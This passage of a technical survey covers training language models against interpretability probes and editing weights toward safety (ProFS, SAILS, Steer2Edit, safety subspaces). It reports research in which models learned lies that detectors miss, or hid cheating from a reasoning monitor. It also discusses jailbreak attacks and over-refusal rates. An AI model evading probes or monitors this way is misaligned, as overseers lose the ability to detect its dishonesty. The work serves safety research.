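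These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team selected the honesty checkpoints on the same 100 MASK prompts used for the reported scores. For each kind of probe, they took the most honest checkpoint that kept 95% of the original ability. With 100 prompts and a true honesty rate around 0.6, the sampling error is about 0.05. The highest of 30 independent scores would, on average, be about 0.10 too high. The real bias should be smaller, because neighboring checkpoints are similar and answer the same prompts. A gain of 0.23 is too large for selection alone to explain, and a gain of 0.16 probably is too. But the difference between 0.63 and 0.70 is only seven prompts, which is too few to establish that the set is better.

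The gain is also harder to interpret because many of the pressure prompts ask for one-sided writing, and a model can score as more honest by declining to write it as asked. When told to produce only a social media post arguing that the Earth is flat, one of the trained models wrote a post debunking the idea. This counts as honest on MASK, but a user who wanted the arguments for a debate class would consider it a failure to follow instructions.

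### Two ways around a probe

A model can lower a probe's score by shifting its activations while writing the same text, as happened with the frozen probes. Reading the score from an unchanged copy of the original model prevents this, because training doesn't change the copy. But the model can still learn to write text that the probe misjudges.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this possibility in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They imagined human raters who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless a lie detector flags it. The detector was a linear probe on the original model's activations, and they used it only to label training data. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1.

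Whether training produced honesty or evasion depended on three things:

- **How many lies the detector caught.** With GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in VSPO, a detector that caught 95% of lies led to a model that lied in 8% of its answers. With one that caught 57%, the model lied in 93%.
- **How freely the model could explore.** DPO learns from answers written in advance and gave lie rates below 25% with realistic detectors. A detector that caught 82% of lies led to 15% lies. GRPO lets the model try out its own answers and learn which ones earn the most.
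- **How closely the KL term tied the model to an honest starting point.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL term brought the lie rate under GRPO close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies.

The rewards show how important exploration was. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

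2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is less than the 1 it would earn by telling the truth whenever p is above one third. At p = 0.57, indiscriminate lying earns only 0.29. The model that lied in 93% of its answers must therefore have found kinds of lies that the detector tends to miss. (The calculation is approximate, because GRPO's rewards came from a second model trained to predict the labels.) More capable models may find such gaps faster, and Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to do so. They recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training on prewritten answers, a strong KL term and a separate monitor that plays no part in training.

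*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared penalizing a probe's score with using the probe to label data, in Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. Fine-tuning the model on toxic comments raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38%. Adding a frozen probe's score to the loss lowered the final share only to 35%. But using a probe to choose the better and worse answer in each DPO pair reduced toxicity from 23% to 14%. Using a text classifier instead reduced it to 11%.

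In the same experiment, training on outputs alone surprisingly made toxicity harder to detect with new probes than training on a probe's judgments did. Newly fitted probes had an AUROC of only 0.770 for toxicity after DPO with the text classifier, compared with 0.926 after DPO with one probe and 0.992 with ten. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features it needs to tell the two answers apart, but they ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy.

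Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probe scores as the reward in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One set of probes flagged claims that might be false, and the model then kept, retracted or corrected each one. Other probes graded each retraction or correction. During training, the reward scores from probes were computed on the original model's activations. The reward also depended on whether the text was readable and on topic.

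Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of this came from running the probes and inserting corrections while the finished model wrote. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and having them in the text made the model more careful afterwards, which accounted for another 35. Only 10 points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, and the trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become vague. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier here than fooling the probes, but they accept that more training might change this. The probes cost about $3,800 to run for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a model that checks claims on the web.

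*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites Cundy and Gleave's work and *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), in which Taufeeque and colleagues used deception probes as a reward penalty, as evidence that the outcome depends on the detector, the training algorithm and regularization. Wehner and Fritz point to work by Gupta and Jenner, in which reinforcement learning taught models to evade linear probes but was much less successful against probes that use attention or take the highest score over all tokens.

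### Should anyone train on interpretability signals?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs and never on what interpretability tools reveal about how it produced them. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior, and training against them teaches the model to hide it. The argument also applies to indirect pressure. If a developer uses a monitor to find and fix faulty training tasks, the faults that remain are the ones the monitor can't detect.

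Mowshowitz's main evidence is an OpenAI study in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and penalized plans to cheat on coding tasks. At first this helped, but with more training the model cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning. The study penalized written reasoning rather than activations, so it doesn't show that probes fail in the same way. But short experiments could miss a similar failure. The Zurich and Tübingen team trained for at most 50 steps and Prasad and colleagues for 360, so both could have stopped while the penalty was still helping.

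Neel Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of good behavior, and that whether internal measures are worse than external ones is an empirical question. Some criteria may be easier to specify internally, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching. Nanda expects these methods to work best when the training data leave the model another easy solution, as with CAFT, because gradient descent then puts little pressure on the model to break the intervention. Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work, goes further and wants interpretability to guide what models learn throughout training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends the practice only partially and grants that it deserves its bad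 reputation.

Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep refitting than about frozen ones. A new probe can probably still read a model that evades a frozen one, but constant refitting pressures the model to become unreadable to any probe. The Zurich and Tübingen results are somewhat reassuring. After training against refitted probes, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the figure was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99. Some later layers became harder to read only when the team fitted new probes from scratch at every step.

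This readability result is narrow because the main test measures only whether the trained model's activations distinguish harmful from benign text in a labeled dataset. A model could recognize harmful text and still hide its own intentions. On MASK, which tests the model's own honesty, the probes were weak even before training, with an AUROC of 0.73 in the original Qwen model and 0.69–0.72 after training. New probes could still read the frozen-probe models, even though those models had evaded the probe used in training and stayed harmful.

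Commenters on Nanda's post made the related objection that once developers have trained against a detector, its failure to flag anything is no longer independent evidence, so they need another detector that wasn't used in training. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many different tools, and that breaking one kind of probe may leave others working. Researchers could test this by training a model against linear probes and then using a different kind of detector to look for lies in the trained model's own answers.

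## Building weight changes from a subspace: toxicity and safety adapters

A penalty on a probe's score doesn't specify how the weights should change to lower it, so models can evade the probe. Developers can also build the weight change from an identified subspace. ProFS computes an edit from a toxic subspace in one step, without training. SAILS trains a LoRA adapter but initializes it in a subspace built from safety features. Steer2Edit turns a steering vector into many small edits, each to one attention head or neuron.

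### Which activation edits fit into the weights

A weight edit can reproduce projection exactly, as the work on refusal showed, if it covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector is harder, because a matrix's output scales with its input while the added vector must stay the same. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) therefore treats these additions as impossible to absorb into the weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) instead puts the vector into a layer's bias, a constant that some layers add to their output. The two views are compatible, but Llama and many other current models have no biases where they would be needed, so a developer would have to add them.

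Steering that varies with the input can also be merged into the model's existing weights. *WAQS* (2026) steers along the gradient of a quadratic probe. This gradient can be merged because it is a matrix times the activation, plus a constant.

### ProFS: projecting toxicity out of the weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, proposed ProFS as a cheaper alternative to DPO. Their data pair ordinary text based on Wikipedia with toxic counterparts written by another language model. The model under study turns each text into one activation per layer. At each layer they want to edit, they then take four steps:

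1. Subtract each non-toxic activation from its toxic partner, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix T₀.
2. Remove the direction that all text shares. If μ is the mean activation of the non-toxic texts, T = T₀ (I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
3. Apply singular value decomposition to T and keep the k leading directions v₁, …, v_k.
4. Project these directions out of the MLP matrix W that writes to the residual stream: W′ = (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − v_k v_kᵀ) W.

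Suppose an activation has three numbers, for common words, toxicity and topic. One toxic text gives (10, 3, 1) and its non-toxic partner gives (9, 0, 1). Another toxic text gives (12, 2, −1) and its partner gives (14, 0, −1). Subtracting each partner from its toxic text cancels the topic and leaves (1, 3, 0) and (−2, 2, 0). The mean of the non-toxic texts is (11.5, 0, 0), and removing its direction from the differences leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Both lie on the toxicity axis, so the edit sets the second row of W to zero.

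Step 2 removes the direction of the average activation. Subtracting the average difference instead would remove much of the toxic signal, as in Im and Li's example of how principal component analysis can fail.

To interpret the directions, Uppaal and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens each one promotes. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), μ promoted commas and words like "the". The first two singular vectors promoted swear words, and the next two promoted topics such as politics. They kept two directions for GPT-2 and ten for four larger models.

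The toxicity figures below are a classifier's scores for GPT-2's continuations of prompts known to provoke toxic text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Training pairs | Toxicity, ProFS | Toxicity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS | Perplexity, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 40.7% | 47.9% | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 30.6% | 47.4% | 31.4 | 29.8 |
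| 500 | 26.8% | 37.6% | 32.5 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 26.6% | 37.6% | 32.3 | 29.8 |

ProFS needed far fewer pairs than DPO. DPO stopped improving after 500 pairs, so more data would probably not have closed the gap. But ProFS raised perplexity by 9%, while DPO barely changed it. On the larger models, average scores on seven ability tests changed by less than a point, though Mistral 7B lost three points on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution.

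Skipping step 2 lowered toxicity to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. Editing layers 15–24 gave the results in the table, but editing layers 1–10 instead raised toxicity to 74.6%.

### Why mislabeled pairs do little harm

Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the 500 pairs. ProFS still reduced toxicity from the untrained model's 48.0% to 28.2%, but DPO raised it to 51.4%.

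Swapping the two members of a pair turns their difference t into −t. The singular directions depend only on the sum of t tᵀ over all pairs, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ = t tᵀ, so the swap doesn't change them. In the example above, swapping the second pair gives (0, −2, 0), which is still on the toxicity axis, but the mean difference would shrink from 2.5 to 0.5.

ProFS is robust to swapped labels because it doesn't use the information about which text is better. It would make almost the same edit if every label were reversed. This works for toxicity because ordinary text contains little of it, so removing the axis can only reduce it. For a preference between two qualities that are both present, such as formal and casual style, projection would remove the whole distinction. ProFS is also still vulnerable to other kinds of bad data. For example, pairs that differ mainly in topic would yield the wrong subspace.

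### The relation to DPO

Uppaal and colleagues call ProFS a "denoised" version of a single DPO step. They assume that the activations in a pair have the form

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻

where the columns of B are the toxic directions, f gives the amount of each, Cg is the shared topic, and u⁺ and u⁻ are noise. Subtraction cancels the topic and step 2 removes μ, which leaves the toxic part plus noise. Singular value decomposition then recovers the toxic subspace with an error that shrinks as the signal grows relative to the noise, as it generally does with more pairs.

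For DPO, they study a simplified model in which the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀ W x). The first training step then changes W in proportion to the average over pairs of

w₊(x⁺)ᵀ − w₋(x⁻)ᵀ

where w₊ and w₋ are the output vectors of the next tokens in the two texts. The toxic directions enter this average through x⁺, along with μ, the topic and the noise. DPO needs many pairs for the noise to average out, whereas ProFS extracts the subspace directly.

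The derivation covers one step in a model with one matrix, while DPO training takes many steps in a deep network. It also places the toxic directions on W's input side, whereas ProFS removes them from W's output. A measurement in GPT-2 is better evidence of a link between the methods. The first DPO gradient for each edited matrix overlapped with the ProFS subspace more than a random matrix did, and the overlap grew with the number of pairs and was larger in later layers. This indicates that the two methods act on related directions, but it doesn't show that they produce the same model.

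ProFS also works on broader preferences. Uppaal and colleagues edited Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. But the judge's preference is a loose measure of safety, since one winning answer responded to a question about building a fake banking website with "you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed, but you'll probably get caught".

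ProFS does not edit the attention matrices or the lower layers, so they can still write into the toxic subspace, as other layers did after Nadaf's local edit.

### SAILS: starting an adapter in a safety subspace

SAILS leaves the final weight change to training but chooses where the training starts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, report safety rates of up to 99.6% with 0.2% of the parameters trained. Their 2025 preprint describes the procedure:

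1. Run safe and unsafe answers through the model, and use an existing SAE to convert the activations at selected layers into features.
2. For each feature, take the difference between its mean activation on safe and on unsafe answers, ignoring the sign. Keep the 30% of features with the largest differences.
3. Stack the SAE directions of these features, find their principal components and form a matrix U of 16 directions at right angles to each other.
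4. Start the adapter BA with B = 0.1 U, then train it as usual.

The training data are 11,532 exchanges in which an assistant resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers, plus some general instruction data.

A normal LoRA adapter starts with B = 0 so that it initially changes nothing. The gradient for A is BᵀG, where G is the gradient for the full matrix W, so it is also zero at the first step and A learns nothing. With SAILS, A can learn from the first step which inputs should produce a change along the 16 chosen directions.

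Nothing keeps the adapter in its original subspace, and by the end of training the subspace that B writes to had turned by an average of 41 to 54 degrees, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues also tried penalizing activations outside the original subspace, which limited the rotation to 10–13 degrees but lowered the smallest model's share of safe answers from 96.8% to 95.2%.

The selection of features may be less specific than it sounds. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features, so if the 30% refers to all of them, Wang and colleagues keep nearly 5,000 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. They then compute principal components with equal weight on every direction, regardless of how much its feature differs between safe and unsafe answers. A language model judged from the features' labels that about 35% of the selected ones concerned safety, compared with under 5% of random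 ones, so the selection favors safety features but still consists mostly of others.

### What the recovery theorem proves

Wang and colleagues argue that safety directions are easier to find in an SAE than in the activations themselves. They suppose that r concepts distinguish safe from unsafe answers and that each has its own direction. The r directions together span the true safety subspace. If P and Q are the matrices that project onto the true and the estimated subspace, the error is

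E = ‖P − Q‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The mean difference between safe and unsafe activations is a single vector inside the true subspace. Squaring the error gives r + 1 − 2 = r − 1, so

E = √(r − 1)

however much data there is. For the SAE, they prove that

E ≤ 2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν)

where ν is the largest error in any of the relevant SAE directions, and σ₀ is smaller the closer the true directions come to being redundant. A better SAE has a smaller ν, so the error can become as small as one likes.

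With r = 4 and σ₀ = 1, if every SAE direction is within 3 degrees of the true one, ν is about 0.05 and the error is at most 0.22, compared with 1.73 for the mean difference. But if the directions are off by 17 degrees, ν is about 0.3 and the theorem's bound is 3.0, which is uninformative because two subspaces of rank 4 can never differ by more than 2.83.

The theorem assumes that only the safety concepts differ on average between the two groups of answers, that each concept has its own SAE feature with little interference from others, and that the SAE's directions are nearly correct. Most of the difficulty of finding the subspace is in these assumptions. SAEs recovered known directions poorly in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, which casts doubt on the last two. The lower bound for the mean difference holds because one vector cannot span several dimensions, so it doesn't apply to methods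 like ProFS, which take several directions from the original activations. The theorem also doesn't cover the reduction to 16 directions or the training afterwards. Other experiments give reason to doubt that safety has its own subspace at all.

### Safety scores and the controls they need

Wang and colleagues tested SAILS on three base models, which had not been through their developers' safety training. Another model, Kimi K2, scored each answer to a harmful request from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 1 or 2 counted as safe. The researchers measured ability as the average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

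| Training | Gemma 2 2B, safe | Ability | Gemma 2 9B, safe | Ability | Llama 3.1 8B, safe | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 0.431 | 57.6% | 0.411 | 62.0% | 0.674 |
| None, with a safety prompt | 88.0% | 0.392 | 94.2% | 0.390 | 90.6% | 0.545 |
| All weights | 89.2% | 0.321 | 92.2% | 0.313 | 92.8% | 0.339 |
| LoRA | 87.6% | 0.362 | 92.4% | 0.350 | 92.0% | 0.652 |
| SAILS | 96.8% | 0.366 | 99.6% | 0.404 | 99.2% | 0.670 |
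| Developer's own alignment | 94.6% | 0.495 | 98.2% | 0.570 | 97.8% | 0.685 |

SAILS did better than ordinary LoRA on all three models. Both methods trained the same share of parameters, 0.19–0.24%, so the small share is not an advantage specific to the SAE subspace.

The gain also held on new requests. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, the average harmfulness score was 1.01–1.08 with SAILS and 1.27–1.54 with LoRA. Under the GCG attack, where lower scores are safer, SAILS models scored 13.1–15.7, LoRA models 20.3–24.7, and the developers' own aligned models 13.0–15.1.

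The ability scores are mostly uninformative for the Gemma models because the untrained models had little measured ability to lose. They score only 0.41–0.43 on these five tests, where random guessing would score about 0.35. The preprint reports two different scores for SAILS on the smaller Gemma model, 0.366 and 0.400. Llama's drop from 0.674 to 0.670 is better evidence that SAILS preserves ability.

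SAILS differs from LoRA in that B starts at a nonzero value and its starting directions come from safety features. Wang and colleagues did not try starting B with 16 random directions of the same size, so faster early learning could explain part or all of the gain. Another result makes this more plausible. In the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, SAE features barely separated safe from unsafe answers, so layer 5 should have been a poor choice if the content of the subspace were decisive. Yet SAILS at layer 5 alone produced 95.4% safe answers, close to the 96.8% from the best combination of layers.

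Amplifying the selected features at run time made answers to harmful prompts less toxic, and suppressing them made the answers more toxic. This shows that the features affect behavior, but not that they explain the adapter's success.

They also did not test whether the models refuse harmless requests. A complete refusal gets the best score, so a model that refused everything would be scored as 100% safe.

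### Steer2Edit: a separate edit for each component

ProFS applies the same projection to every matrix it edits in a layer. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use steering vectors to decide how much to change each attention head and each MLP neuron. They compute a mean-difference vector v for the attention output and another for the MLP output of every layer. For a component with output matrix W and average input μ, they measure

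g = cos(v, Wμ)

which is positive if the component usually writes along v and negative if it usually writes against it. The strength of its edit is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where a larger ρ makes all edits smaller and α controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a head with g = 0.5 gets λ = 8.5, one with g = −0.3 gets −3.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit.

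Sun and colleagues write the edit itself as a rank-1 matrix that responds most to the inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v. Their formula simplifies to

W′ = (I + c v̂ v̂ᵀ) W, with c = λ / ‖Wᵀ v̂‖

where v̂ is v rescaled to length one. With c = −1, this is the familiar projection. A positive c amplifies whatever the component already writes along v. As *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* points out, amplification cannot create a feature that is absent, whereas adding a vector can.

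To make models refuse more often, Sun and colleagues compared refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones, so the resulting vector may represent harmful topics as well as refusal. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with GCG and with ADV-LLM, a stronger method that trains a model to write the attack. The edit raised the average refusal rate from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on math, code and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

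The original model refused 60.1% of about 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, and the edited model refused 66.4%. With ordinary steering at a strength that caused nearly the same over-refusal (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of attacks. The edit is therefore more selective than steering, though it increases over-refusal.

The loss of other abilities varies between models. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but accuracy on school math fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. On a Qwen model that also takes images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, and the average score on text questions fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%.

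Putting the edit in the weights lets the model run on standard fast-serving software, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the edit too. It is less clear that this improves the model's behavior. The formula only rescales part of each component's output, so code could do exactly the same at run time. The better trade-off must then come from choosing and weighting the components. AUSteer, a run-time method that selects individual units, reached 87.5% refusals with 16.0% ability, or 77.2% refusals with 30.2% ability. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of components from the effect of the form of the edit.

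### Toxic words, refusals and values

The main ProFS score measures how toxic a base model's continuations are, which depends heavily on vocabulary. SAILS's safety rate mostly measures refusal of harmful requests. Steer2Edit's score measures refusal when an attack accompanies the request, and Sun and colleagues also tested truthfulness. Their edit of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share of questions on which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one from 40.3% to 53.1%, while its average ability score fell from 65.8% to 62.7%.

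A high refusal rate does not show that a model's values have changed. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still flatter its user, hide a mistake or cause harm during a task that was not phrased as a harmful request. None of the three teams tested for these behaviors or asked the kind of open-ended questions that reveal emergent misalignment.

A steering vector can produce the right answer without recreating the internal state from which the model would normally produce it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering on one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The vectors that changed the answers were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activations when the model did the target task naturally. Steering at the natural length had little effect. A weight edit built from such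 a vector could have the same limitation, although Shih and colleagues did not test weight edits.

It is also unknown whether these changes last, because none of the three teams fine-tuned their finished models further. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* reports that a behavior can return after fine-tuning even though the weight edit that suppressed it is still in place. A developer relying on one of these methods would therefore have to repeat the safety tests after any later training, even on harmless data, because training on such data made the probe-trained Llama models harmful again.

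## Whether safety has a subspace of its own

If a model's safety training occupied its own subspace, developers could protect that subspace during later fine-tuning, or remove harmful changes from a fine-tuned model and keep the useful ones. SAILS, which starts its adapter in a subspace built from safety features, relies on a weak version of this idea. *LSSF*, a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, relies on the stronger assumption that safety has a low-rank subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from the model's general capabilities. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also bases its defense on a "safety-sensitive subspace".

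Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They found none in either the weights or the activations. The subspaces that strongly affected safety also strongly affected useful skills.

### Keeping an update inside a candidate subspace

Developers of open models often release both a base model and an aligned version that has learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights and applied singular value decomposition to the difference. The k leading output directions of this difference form the candidate safety subspace. They built another candidate in the same way after fine-tuning base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails.

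They then fine-tuned the aligned models further, either on 20,000 math problems or on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. If the columns of U are the candidate's directions and P = U Uᵀ, each resulting weight change T splits into two parts:

T = P T + (I − P) T

Adding only P T to the aligned model keeps the update inside the candidate subspace, and adding only (I − P) T keeps it outside. The share of an update's squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace, for both harmful and math data, as it did for random subspaces. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful updates should lie mostly inside it and math updates mostly outside.

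The leading directions had a larger effect on behavior than random ones. The table shows the results of keeping only the part of each update that lies within a quarter of the available directions. The math accuracy figures are for models fine-tuned on math, and the harmfulness scores are for models fine-tuned on unsafe answers. GPT-4o mini scored the harmfulness of these models' answers to a standard set of harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

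| Model | Measure | Before | Random quarter | Leading quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Math accuracy | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Math accuracy | 13% | 17% | 21% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Math accuracy | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

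On the Qwen model, the leading quarter produced 43% of the full gain in math and 46% of the full increase in harmfulness, compared with about 20% of each for a random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, whatever its purpose. The Llama 2 7B results fit this conclusion less well. The leading quarter produced 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter, but 40% of the math gain, compared with 30%. The math shares are rough, though, because one point of accuracy is a tenth of the full gain.

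### Filtering out the harmful part

Developers are more likely to face a useful dataset with some harmful examples, so the team fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% unsafe answers and removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Math accuracy and harmfulness fell together as the team removed more directions. Removing the leading directions reduced math accuracy more than removing random ones did, but it didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

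Keeping only the part of the mixed update inside the subspace didn't separate math ability from harmfulness either. With half of the directions kept, Llama 2 7B had a math accuracy of 25% and a harmfulness score of 2.15, the same as with a random subspace of that size.

These results aren't explained by a general loss of ability or by blanket refusal. In the two Qwen models where the team checked, general-knowledge scores changed by no more than about a point, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests. Projecting at a single layer didn't separate safety from math at any of the ten layers the team tried. The results also held for a Llama model whose safety training used DPO.

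The candidates are a weaker part of the study. The change from a base model to an aligned one includes everything the developer taught the model, such as following instructions, so its leading directions would probably affect many tasks. The candidate from safety training alone should isolate safety better, but that training left the model mostly unsafe, which makes it poorly suited to finding a safety subspace. The training lowered the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's own aligned version scored 1.74.

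### Comparing the subspaces directly

A safety subspace might also lie outside the leading directions of both candidates. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the alignment, harmful and math updates. They used the same overlap measure as Nadaf, except that they divide by the smaller rank when the subspaces differ in rank.

If safety has its own subspace, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both act on it, since one builds safety and the other damages it. Their updates should then overlap more with each other than with the math update, even if they push in opposite directions, because the measure ignores that difference. But the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. The harmful and math updates typically overlapped most.

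The training procedure may explain part of this. The harmful and math updates started from the same weights and used the same optimizer and learning rate, while the alignment update came from the developer's training, which was quite different. The shared setup alone could make two short fine-tunes resemble each other.

To test activations, the team ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of math problems and two of harmful or toxic text. They recorded every layer's activation at the last generated token and measured how much the datasets' main directions overlapped. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the math problems. The team concluded that safety is not linearly separable in activations.

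This conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (10, 1) and (8, 1), and two harmless prompts have (10, −1) and (8, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, the highest possible value. Yet the two kinds of prompt can be separated perfectly by the sign of the second number. The overlap depends mostly on the directions with the most variation, and the difference between harmful and harmless text may account for little of that variation. The probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments could already distinguish harmful from harmless text fairly well in the original models. The activation result is therefore evidence against a region that only harmful prompts use, but there can still be a direction that distinguishes them from harmless ones.

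### How far narrower targets escape the problem

The results on weight updates are a serious problem for defenses that filter updates through a general safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues expect any gain in safety from this approach to come with a comparable loss of usefulness. They object to the assumption that the directions used for steering form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning, but they don't dispute that steering can control refusals at a particular layer of a particular model.

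The best reply is that successful methods usually aim at something narrower than safety. CAFT removes particular concepts that people have identified, and each persona vector represents one trait. SAE features are narrower still, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test them. A single trait could have a usable direction even if the whole of what a model learns in alignment training does not. This would explain how CAFT could prevent most misaligned answers while keeping over 80% of what the model learned from the insecure-code data.

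But interventions on narrower subspaces have also affected other behavior when researchers checked. Nadaf's projection eliminated the financial advice the data were meant to teach, and strong preventative steering against evil kept a model from learning to write in capital letters. Only about 35% of the features that SAILS selected concerned safety. A narrow target makes an edit less likely to change other behavior, but researchers still have to measure what else changes. Narrow targets also don't solve the original problem, because a developer who wants to preserve safety through arbitrary later training needs protection from failures nobody has identified yet.

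Another reply is that safety might be easier to separate in different coordinates. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety is spread across many of a model's original weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects the activations entering a weight matrix W while the model reads harmful requests followed by refusals. With these activations as the columns of H, the method computes

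H Hᵀ = U Σ Uᵀ and W̃ = W U

The columns of U are orthogonal directions, ordered by how large the model's activations on the safety data are along them. Rewriting W as W̃ doesn't change what the model computes, since W = W̃ Uᵀ. The method then freezes the 10% of entries in W̃ that most affect the loss on the refusals and fine-tunes the rest.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on school math, then tested it with harmful requests, most of them disguised by a jailbreak. The requests succeeded 20.8% of the time without protection and 6.9% with WSR-Tune, while math accuracy was 41.2% without protection and 39.0% with WSR-Tune. Applying the same freezing rule to the original weights gave a success rate of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%, so most of the protection came from choosing which weights to freeze. WSR-Tune's new coordinates helped more in a Llama 2 model with separate safety tuning,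 where harmful requests succeeded 53.8% of the time after fine-tuning without freezing, 34.0% with a tenth of the original weights frozen, and 14.7% with WSR-Tune.

These results show that partial separation can be useful. WSR-Tune only requires the unfrozen weights to have enough capacity for the new task, so it doesn't have to identify the harmful part of an update. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) gives another reason to expect some success, since the gradients from safety examples lie in a low-rank subspace that a single refusal example nearly spans. However, low rank doesn't imply separation, because a few directions could be enough to restore refusals even if useful skills also depend on them.

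### Refusal has several directions

Refusal is a much narrower target than safety, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* suggested that one direction was enough to control it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found more than one such direction. They used gradient descent, rather than a comparison of average activations, to search for directions that control refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

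In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_n b_n, with no λ negative

where the b's are directions at right angles. The cones had up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger ones had only a weak effect. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension.

Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction and found that another, at right angles to it, also became weaker in later layers. Removing the first direction doesn't change the activation along the second at that layer, but later layers can use the first to compute what they write along the second. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They found several directions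 that nearly met this requirement and still affected refusal, though each further direction had a weaker effect.

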